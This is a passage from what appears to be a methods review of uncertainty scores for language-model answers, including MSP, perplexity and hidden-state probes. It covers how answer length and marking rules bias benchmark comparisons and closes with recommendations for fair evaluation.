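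The SciQ results also call for caution, because they depend on the choice of baseline. With Llama, MSP and perplexity have the same PRR on TriviaQA and CoQA, but on SciQ MSP scores 0.58 and perplexity, which corrects for length, only 0.20. If ProbeDrift had used perplexity as its baseline, the leave-one-out SAPLMA probe would have nearly tied with it on short answers, at 0.46 against 0.45. Longer SciQ answers may really be wrong more often, for instance if the model rambles when it doesn't know, or the marking may be biased against them. Still, the advantage of label-free scores on short answers doesn't depend on MSP alone, since Deg, which doesn't multiply token probabilities, scores 0.55 on SciQ and matches MSP's average of 0.57.

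On long-answer tasks, differences in answer length can make MSP perform worse. Llama's bare "yes" or "no" answers on PubMedQA receive low AlignScore values, but they tend to have a high MSP because they are short. If Gemma answers in the same way, this could help explain why MSP has a PRR of −0.21 with Gemma on PubMedQA, while perplexity has 0.20.

Human judgements could settle how much these biases matter. Stacey and colleagues and Srey and colleagues later compared marking rules with human judgements, but neither group used those judgements to rank the uncertainty scores again. Liang and colleagues observe that papers often don't state how they define correctness, and that researchers then compare results based on different definitions.

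### The minimum for a fair comparison

Stacey and colleagues recommend that future studies include both a label-free score based on token probabilities and a small network on middle-layer hidden states. They also ask for tests on near and far shifts, short and long answers, and datasets that earlier papers used. They want researchers to publish more cases where a method fails.

For a fair comparison, every method should also score the same unit of text (an entity, a claim or a whole answer), and the label-free baseline should suit that unit. For whole answers, studies should report MSP, perplexity and answer length as separate scores. If length alone performs well, researchers should check the marks given to the answers before drawing conclusions about the other scores.

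At least some of the test marks should come from people, or from a judging model that people have checked on the same kind of answer. These marks should also be independent of the rule that produced the training labels, so that a trained estimator gets no credit for copying that rule's mistakes. All methods should be evaluated using the same marks, but ProbeDrift doesn't report results for all methods using GPT-5's marks.

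Studies should report results separately for each dataset and for groups of questions that differ greatly in difficulty. They also need several random seeds when training involves randomness.
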